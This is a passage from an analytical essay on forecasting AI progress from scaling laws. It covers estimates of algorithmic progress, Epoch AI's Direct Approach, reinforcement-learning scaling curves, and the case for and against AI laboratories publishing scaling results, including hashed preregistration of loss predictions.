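Whitfill tested the argument on simulated results, using the real dataset sizes and dates. With true progress set at 45% a year, the method estimated it at 93% when the correlation between data and hidden algorithm quality was −0.5, and at 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. Nobody knows the size or sign of the real correlation.

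He also makes a rough guess at the size of the error. Controlled experiments give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' data gave about 0.04, which suggests they overstated progress by a factor of nine. A gain of 2.7 times a year would then shrink to about 1.12 times. Ho, in his later review for Epoch AI, accepted that the criticism might be devastating.

The factor of nine is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Whitfill took 0.37 from the refit of the Chinchilla law, and using DeepMind's own published exponent of 0.28 would make the factor seven. More importantly, Ho and colleagues generally left out the irreducible loss because their data could not determine it, and that alone makes the exponent look small. In the refit, a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.63, of which only 0.46 comes from limited data. Its total loss responds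 to extra data as if the exponent were 0.3658 × 0.46/2.63 = 0.06. Leaving out the irreducible loss shrinks the measured effect of each passing year by the same proportion, so the ratio of that effect to the exponent barely changes. Whitfill's general objection still holds, but most of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37 could exist without selection bias.

Published fits help here because the experimenters held the algorithm fixed while they varied the data. Whitfill recommends more experiments of that kind. Forecasters would benefit from them, since Ho's review found estimates of software progress ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review also describes a simple comparison that needs few assumptions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions with the same training compute, which implies a twofold to fivefold gain a year.

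### Dating transformative AI from a loss curve

The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed in 2023, is the most ambitious forecast built on a loss formula. Its premise is that an AI model could do much of a scientist's work if an expert couldn't tell its scientific writing from a human's. Epoch AI turned the approach into a model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive, which it defines as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed.

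If the irreducible loss E measures how unpredictable human text really is, then L − E is the average evidence per token, in nats, that a text came from the model. An ideal judge adds up this evidence until it is sure. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Choose how many tokens a human expert should have to read before spotting the machine. Epoch AI's 80% range is 2,000 to 222,000, based on the length of a scientific paper.
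2. Divide by a "slowdown factor", because people notice less than an ideal judge would. Epoch AI's median is 53.1.
3. Calculate the value of L − E at which an ideal judge would need that many tokens, and use the scaling law to find the compute that reaches it.
4. Compare the result with projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to find the year in which someone could afford the run.

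For a text of 21,000 tokens, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, an ideal judge would need 21,000/53.1, or about 400 tokens. If being sure means odds of ten to one, the judge needs ln 10 = 2.3 nats, so L − E must fall to 2.3/400 = 0.0058. With the refitted Chinchilla coefficients, an optimally sized model reaches that value at about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. With DeepMind's rounded exponents, which Epoch AI used, it takes about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, roughly 300 times as much.

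The same error would have wasted only about 20% of a rival's compute at Gopher's budget, but this forecast extrapolates the curve far beyond the data, where a small change in the exponent has a very large effect.

Better coefficients would not make the forecast precise, because the subjective inputs matter even more. In the calculation above, moving the slowdown factor from Epoch AI's 15th percentile (9.84) to its 85th (290) changes the compute requirement by a factor of more than 100 million. The method also requires E to match the real unpredictability of scientific writing to within a few thousandths of a nat. But a fitted E describes one mixture of training text, and the value for the Chinchilla data changed by 0.12 when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit.

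Epoch AI treats this compute requirement as a soft upper limit, since there may be ways to automate science that take less compute than imitating scientists' prose. It therefore moves each requirement towards 10^25 FLOP, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. With its default inputs, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, a median date of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI warns that these numbers are not its researchers' overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

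### From loss to abilities

Most forecasters care about what a model can do, and the loss is only loosely connected to that. OpenAI tried to predict both for GPT-4. Its second forecast used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Here α and k are new constants. Suppose a small model's average corresponds to a pass rate of 10%, so that the left-hand side is 2.30. With k = 0.10, a thousand times more compute halves it to 1.15, which is a pass rate of 32%. With k = 0.15 the result is 44%.

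OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and used smaller models' results to sort the others into six groups by difficulty. It then predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The predictions were accurate for the group OpenAI published and almost as accurate for the rest, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method only covers problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, since a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore can't predict abilities that small models lack entirely, which are the ones forecasters would most like to predict. OpenAI also describes a task on which earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well.

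Later work by Hu, Pan and colleagues (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026) found that, across 66 tasks, accuracy on some rises steadily as models grow, while on others it levels off or falls. They argue that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful information and that no simple formula fits every task. They trained a neural network on the records of open models to predict accuracy from token-level losses and the accuracy so far. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. But the network needs data from the early part of a training run, which outsiders can't get for a closed model.

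The training data also changes what a given loss means. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits the loss on a test set with a formula whose floor depends on both the test set and the training text. Two models with the same loss on their own training text can therefore have different losses on, say, mathematics, however large they become. Companies keep changing their data, so a forecaster can't assume that last year's relation between loss and test scores still holds.

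Forecasters can also skip the loss and relate compute directly to test scores across many public models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with six benchmarks and about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores near the top of the range at each level of pretraining compute. The curve estimates the score a developer can expect to reach with that much compute and the usual further training. The paper also fits the curves to older models and checks them against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve was within 2% of the expected share. In mathematical reasoning, newer models kept scoring higher for the same compute, so the old curve soon went out of date.

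This approach needs each model's pretraining compute but no laboratory's internal fit, and it works best where progress comes mainly from pretraining. Even correctly predicted test scores may not translate into commercial value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical improvement was consistent with scaling laws.

### Fits for reinforcement learning

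Chinchilla's formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning after pretraining, which is the source of much recent progress. In this stage, the model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used over ten times as much compute for this stage in its reasoning model o3 as in o1.

They ran the largest public study of how the results grow with compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. The pass rate R can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

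R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. They held back 1,000 problems from training, had the model try each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and fitted the curve to the average pass rate. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fit less stable.

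A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the run up to 45,000. Three identical smaller runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02 either way.

These extrapolations cover a factor of two or three in compute, whereas OpenAI's covered a factor of 10,000 for GPT-4. They also apply to one model and one recipe. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and longer answers and larger batches raised it too. A forecaster who took the ceiling of a public recipe as the limit of reinforcement learning would underestimate what a better recipe can do. Rivals gain more from this study, because it tested which choices raise the ceiling and which only help a model reach it sooner, and combined the best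 ones in a recipe called ScaleRL. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also helps with planning by giving power laws for the best model size, batch size and learning rate as compute grows.

The early part of the curve may not show whether there is a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, then followed the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the constant-gain formula, while a run trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well, but their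 predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable.

An invented run shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. It starts at a pass rate of 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. The straight line passes through the same results at 5,000 and 20,000 hours:

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
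| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 160,000 | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| 640,000 | 59.4% | 80.0% |

A forecaster with results up to 20,000 hours could not choose between the two forecasts. Even for a run twice as long, they would differ by 1.3 points, which is within the variation that Khatri and colleagues saw between identical runs. By 640,000 hours, they differ by 20 points.

Meta published a curve of this kind for Muse Spark in April 2026, showing that pass rates rose linearly as training steps grew exponentially. Meta measured the pass rates on the training problems rather than new ones, and counted compute in steps. Outsiders don't know how much compute a step takes, so they can't calculate how much the next gain would require.

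In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used benchmark results that OpenAI had released for its reasoning models to estimate the gains from extra reinforcement learning compute. He compared them with the gains from extra inference compute, which lets the finished model reason for longer when it answers a question. By his reading, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He concludes that developers could afford such increases only because they started from very little, and that further progress of this kind will depend mostly on longer and more expensive answers.

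If a developer starts with reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pretraining compute, as in R1-Zero's figures, a 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times as much compute as pretraining did. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind the 10,000 is thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. A ratio read from a few charts could easily be wrong by a large factor, and only the companies that trained the models have the results to correct it.

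### Indicators that need no laboratory fit

Forecasters in 2026 can follow several trends without any scaling law. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so it can still track progress after models reach the top score on any single test. Studies of coding uplift compare how much work programmers finish with and without AI, and revenue shows how much customers will pay. Researchers can build these measures with access to the finished product, people who use it, or company accounts, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

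These indicators also combine gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning, data and better tools, so a forecaster can use them without knowing how a laboratory divides its effort. They are less sensitive to small errors than a forecast based on loss. Suppose a model's time horizon is 8 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, takes 4.4 doublings, which is about 18 months at four months per doubling and about 26 at six. A 50% error in the growth rate moves the date by less than a year, while a much smaller error in a loss exponent changes the Direct Approach's compute requirement several hundredfold.

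Each indicator has its own weakness. A test suite can't measure horizons much longer than its longest tasks. Ho points out that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work, although he thinks this should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical. Uplift depends on which programmers and tasks a study includes, and revenue depends on prices and competition as well as ability.

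Forecasters can't tell from a trend alone why it is continuing. If a time horizon has kept doubling on schedule for two years, the cause may be larger pretraining runs or reinforcement learning that started from a low base and will soon become too expensive to scale up much further. A forecaster who can't separate the two will have no warning before the trend slows.

### What only a current frontier fit could show

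The most valuable thing a laboratory could tell forecasters is whether pretraining at the largest compute budgets still improves models as much as earlier runs predicted. Outsiders can't work this out from public formulas, because the effect is too small. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, raising compute from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP lowers the loss of an optimally sized model from 1.880 to 1.859, or by 1.1%. That is about half the typical error that Bryant and Liu found for the Chinchilla formula on DeepMind's largest runs. To notice that the gain had fallen by half, a forecaster would need a prediction accurate to well under 0.5% and fitted to the model's own data, tokenizer and recipe, and only the developer has such a prediction.

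Forecasters also lack other numbers that laboratories have. A laboratory knows whether its reinforcement-learning curves are approaching a ceiling, and how that ceiling moves when it starts from a larger pretrained model. It can also measure its algorithmic progress directly, as the compute-equivalent gain of this year's method over last year's. Meta claimed that Muse Spark matches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with over ten times less compute. According to Fortune (2026), this followed nine months of rebuilding Meta's architecture, optimization and data. The claim is close to Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain a year for the whole field. But it is a company's account of its own product, and one comparison with an older model can't show how fast other laboratories are improving.

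Forecasters could use much of this information without the training recipe behind it. To judge whether returns to pretraining are flattening, they would need a laboratory's predicted loss for its last large run, the actual loss, and roughly how far the prediction extrapolated, but not the learning rate, batch size or parameter count.

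## Arguments for publishing, withholding or publishing in part

The leading closed developers once published their work on scaling laws in detail and now keep most of it private, while several smaller companies and open projects release almost all of theirs. Both groups give reasons, but they rarely separate the parts of a scaling result that help rivals from the parts that help forecasters.

### What the closed laboratories do

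The clearest policy is in Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement from 2023 that was still online in July 2026. Anthropic counts research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities work, which it says it generally doesn't publish because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. A learning-rate formula or allocation law for its own models would presumably count as capabilities work too.

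OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, still online in June 2026, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises wide access to the company's models but doesn't mention publishing its research. He also calls OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2's weights misplaced. That counts a little against laboratories' predictions of harm from disclosure, though GPT-2 was far weaker than today's models.

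Google DeepMind's practice is harder to establish because the best account comes from the press. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported on changes at the company, citing seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI face a six-month embargo, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues before they can publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. The reported motive was to keep a competitive edge, whereas Anthropic cites safety. The rules may have changed since, but Google DeepMind, which published the Chinchilla law, would probably be more cautious about publishing a similar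 result now.

### Why open developers publish

Li and colleagues at StepFun say they released Step Law to help others reproduce and extend the work, and to spare companies extensive tuning. They put a free calculator online and at first promised to release their loss measurements and trained models gradually. According to their later abstract, all the code, data and checkpoints are now public. *Farseer*, a scaling law based on nearly 1,000 models and about 3 million GPU-hours, came with a similar promise. Krajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, released every loss and test score from models with up to 17 billion parameters.

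Others publish to fill in what an earlier paper left out. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2024) criticizes OpenAI's 2020 paper for giving formulas without the full method for finding their constants. The team, at the Chinese company Meituan, wrote out the steps and reported that fits to models with 1 million to 60 million parameters could predict the loss of a model with 33 billion. They quote Altman's remark that "scaling laws are decided by god" and the constants by members of the technical staff. Their results are consistent with this, since changing the tokenizer, data, context length or model design altered the constants a great deal but not the form of the law.

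Companies also have reasons to publish that their abstracts don't mention. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review that advises AI laboratories, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note that sharing research can attract investors and talented staff. A company behind the frontier also gives up little by publishing, because the leading companies have probably done similar experiments already.

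### Did the Chinchilla paper create more capable developers?

Wasil and colleagues suggest that the Chinchilla paper "may have increased the number of actors capable of developing powerful language models". They make the claim in one clause of their introduction and don't estimate the effect. For the claim to be true, developers must have learned something from the paper that they wouldn't soon have learned anyway. That knowledge must also have made a strong model cheaper to develop, and some developers must have been able to afford the lower cost but not the higher one.

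The evidence on whether developers needed DeepMind's paper is mixed. Even OpenAI and DeepMind had been misled by Kaplan's law for two years, so other developers would not necessarily have found the correct result themselves. But EleutherAI had already trained a model on 24 tokens per parameter without knowing of DeepMind's result, and Porian and colleagues later found the right exponent with a tiny fraction of GPT-3's compute.

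The paper did reduce the compute needed to train a strong model. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, an optimally sized model could have matched GPT-3's loss with 61% of the compute, but it would have needed about 780 billion tokens of text, 2.6 times as many as GPT-3 used. BigScience had only 341 billion, so it would have had to train on its data more than twice over to get the full saving.

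Nobody has counted the developers who could afford 61% of GPT-3's compute but not all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of developers who can afford a compute budget C is proportional to C^(−k). Cutting the required budget to 61% would then multiply that number by 0.61^(−k). Ten developers would become about 16 if k = 1, or about 13 if k = 0.5.

These developers could match the fixed standard of GPT-3. The leaders could use the same rule to build better models, so the number of developers close to the frontier may not have grown. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model at almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio, but it wasn't a new entrant because it had already built OPT-175B. The claim is therefore plausible if it means a modest increase in the number of developers who could reach the 2020 level. The one-sentence finding that data should grow with model size would have been enough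 to cause that increase.

### The case for withholding

Wasil and colleagues argue that a laboratory should lean towards waiting when it is unsure, because it can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. This argument is good for a finding that nobody else has, but weak for another learning-rate formula for dense models, because rivals can use the earlier ones. Published rules also become outdated as models grow. OpenAI's 2020 rule for the learning rate, which Li and colleagues print as 0.003239 − 0.0001395·ln N, becomes negative at about 12 billion parameters. Withheld findings don't always stay secret, either. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a former OpenAI researcher said breakthroughs tend to spread informally.

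A second argument for withholding is that publication helps the least careful developers. Wasil and colleagues point out that even if 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are cautious, the other 10% may be the most likely to scale up and deploy a dangerous model. They think publishing to everyone helps that 10% disproportionately. Whether this is true of scaling formulas depends on how much a reckless developer can spend. One with a frontier budget could repeat Step Law's experiments for a tiny share of it. One with far less compute would gain more from the published formulas, but it could also tune a small proxy model instead. Both would be limited more by a lack of chips than by a lack of formulas. Wasil and colleagues also concede that keeping knowledge among a few leaders is only desirable if those leaders are responsible.

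Another argument for withholding is that publication could intensify racing. If 20 laboratories are within three months of the leader, each will feel more pressure to cut back on safety than if the leader were far ahead. But withholding helps only if it lengthens the lead, and withholding a learning-rate formula doesn't lengthen it by much. GPT-3's published settings saved EleutherAI an estimated two weeks, and a well-funded rival can run most of the small tests needed to find such settings at the same time. Withholding details of data or architecture could lengthen the lead more.

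The case for secrecy is stronger for settings that a laboratory has tested at frontier scale. No public formula is based on runs that large, and a rival might spend a tenth of its final run's compute finding the same settings.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of publishing can reply that someone else will release a similar rule anyway. Li and colleagues' comparison table lists six earlier laws for learning rate or batch size, from OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Meituan, the MiniCPM team and Porian's group. In a hypothetical field of ten laboratories, each with an independent 10% chance of publishing a rule in a given year, the chance that at least one publishes is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If one laboratory decides never to publish, the chance falls only to 61% (1 − 0.9^9).

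A 39% chance of another year's secrecy could still be worth having if the rule is valuable. The example also assumes that laboratories decide independently, which may not be true at the frontier, where the leaders all have commercial reasons to stay quiet. The public record supports the prediction for small and medium-sized models, but gives little reason to expect anyone to publish the settings of a current frontier run.

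Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. DeepMind's team missed the faults in its Chinchilla fit until Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a figure. More recently, Romanyukov and colleagues found that Step Law's learning rates were far too high for very small models. They released their code, settings and run logs, so others can check whether the difference comes from model size or from their unusual data. A sceptic could answer that corrections also help rivals, and that a laboratory can pay its own staff to look for errors. But the Chinchilla error survived inside a strong laboratory for two years, and it led Epoch AI to overstate the compute requirement in one of its forecasts several hundredfold.

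Forecasters and regulators also need evidence about whether scaling still works. Researchers inside the laboratories already have it, so releasing it would mostly inform outsiders. This is an argument for publishing results, though, not for publishing the settings behind them.

### What each item would give away

The table lists seven things a laboratory could release. Entries marked with a dagger are inferences, and the others are based on measurements or estimates from published work.

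| Item released | What a rival saves | What a forecaster learns |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect, such as "use more text per parameter" | In 2022, up to 39% of a run for a model proportioned like GPT-3†; now nothing† | That better-proportioned models will beat the old trend† |
| Functional form | Part of a refit: Schaipp's form needed 28% of Step Law's runs | Whether loss has a floor, and how to extrapolate towards it |
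| Exponents | A fit that takes about 0.06% of Gopher's compute | How fast returns shrink, but not the loss itself |
| Full coefficients | Little more than the exponents save, because data and tokenizers differ† | Expected loss, with typical errors of 2% to 10% for Chinchilla's formula |
| Hyperparameter settings | About 8% of project compute for copies of GPT-3; perhaps 10% of a frontier run† | Almost nothing† |
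| Raw run data | The sweep, if the rival would have repeated it: over $1 million for Step Law† | How uncertain the fit is, and whether another formula works better |
| Loss prediction registered before training | Almost nothing† | Whether a large run improved as much as expected† |

Hyperparameter settings probably help a frontier rival the most but are almost useless to a forecaster, while the opposite is true of a registered prediction. It is hardest to decide whether to publish raw data, because they help both groups. For example, Bryant and Liu needed the Farseer runs to show that their formula extrapolated better than Chinchilla's, and a rival could use the same runs to plan a model.

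Marin, an open model-building project, has shown that registered predictions can be accurate. *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Before training the largest, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, the team registered a forecast based on the smaller ones. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. If the gain from ten times more compute halved, the loss at 10^26 FLOP would change by about 0.5%, so forecasts this accurate would be good enough to detect it. But Marin's largest run used a thousand times less compute than that, and nobody outside the closed laboratories knows whether their forecasts are as good.

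The team then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252, and the model's actual loss was lower. Either good training or a cautious forecast could explain this result, so outsiders would need to see the errors of several earlier predictions to interpret it. Preregistration does prevent the common problem of choosing the formula after seeing the result.

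### Predictions without coefficients

A laboratory could publish the losses it expects at several compute budgets and withhold its formula, but anyone can recover part of the formula from three such losses. For example, the refitted Chinchilla law gives losses of 2.629, 2.175 and 1.974 at three budgets, each 100 times the last, with Gopher's budget as the largest.

1. The first step lowers the loss by 0.454 and the second by 0.201, so the gains shrink by a factor of 2.26.
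2. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−γ), then 100^γ = 2.26 and γ = 0.177.
3. The floor is 1.974 − 0.201/(2.26 − 1) = 1.81.

If a lab published only its curve of loss against compute, a forecaster could predict the loss at any compute budget. A rival still wouldn't know how to divide its compute between model size and training data, because the curve's exponent, γ = αβ/(α + β), fits many pairs of α and β, the exponents for model size and data. If α and β are both 0.357, γ is 0.178 and the best model size grows as C^0.50, where C is compute. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.44, γ is the same but the best size grows as C^0.59. The curve also doesn't include the learning rate or batch size.

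If a laboratory publishes a loss curve measured on a public text, a rival can compare the curve with its own and see how far behind it is, which might persuade the rival to invest more or to hire the laboratory's staff. Predictions of loss on a private text, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, prevent this comparison but are much less useful to forecasters. Comparisons between companies also require loss per character or per byte, because tokenizers differ.

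### Delays and ranges

An embargo affects only the rivals that fix their plans while it lasts. If DeepMind had held back the Chinchilla paper for six months, it would have appeared in September 2022. The delay would not have affected BigScience, which was already training BLOOM when the paper came out in March. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 after about five months of computing, so it might have learned of the result barely in time, or too late. A six-month delay could therefore set a rival back by a whole generation of models. Forecasters would usually lose less, since they can add an old result to a long-run trend.

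If a laboratory delayed publishing a registered prediction, the prediction would lose its value as evidence unless outsiders could check its date. Wasil and colleagues recommend storing sensitive findings in private repositories with time stamps, and a simple form of this would suit loss predictions. Before training, the laboratory combines its prediction with a long random string and publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the two. After the run, it reveals the prediction and the string so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Without the random string, a rival could discover the prediction early by trying every plausible loss, since there are only a few thousand to three decimal places. The laboratory would also have to reveal every prediction it registered, so that it could not show only the accurate ones.

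Publishing ranges instead of exact values works badly for batch sizes and loss predictions. In the public data, batch sizes from half to double the best value waste at most about 5% of compute, so a rival told only that the best batch size lies within such a range could pick the middle and do well. A forecaster given a loss to within 1% either way would learn very little, because ten times more compute at the frontier improves the loss by only about that much. Ranges make more sense for training compute, because forecasters can use an estimate that is within a factor of two.

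### Confidential filing

Developers could also give the numbers to a regulator in confidence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and hand it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, with some exemptions for open models. The documentation listed in Annex XI includes the architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices in training and the reasons for them, information about the data, training compute and time, and energy consumption. The Model Documentation Form in the EU's 2025 code of practice provides a template for this information.

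Neither the annex nor the form lists a scaling-law fit or a predicted loss by name, though the question about design choices might cover how a developer chose its model size. An official couldn't tell from model size and compute alone whether larger runs were bringing the expected gains. The official would also need the loss the developer predicted before training and the actual loss, both measured on the same text.

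In the United States, OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that emphasize public reporting on catastrophic-risk evaluations and safety incidents. Those reports would describe the dangers of particular models but would not have to show whether scaling is on track. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a March 2025 agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft committed to sharing information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Competitors get information from such an arrangement well before forecasters do.

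Filing predictions with a regulator would keep them from competitors if the regulator could protect them. It would help outside forecasters only if the regulator published a summary, such as how many of the year's largest runs missed their predicted loss and by how much. Because there are only a few frontier runs a year, even that summary might reveal which company had missed its prediction.
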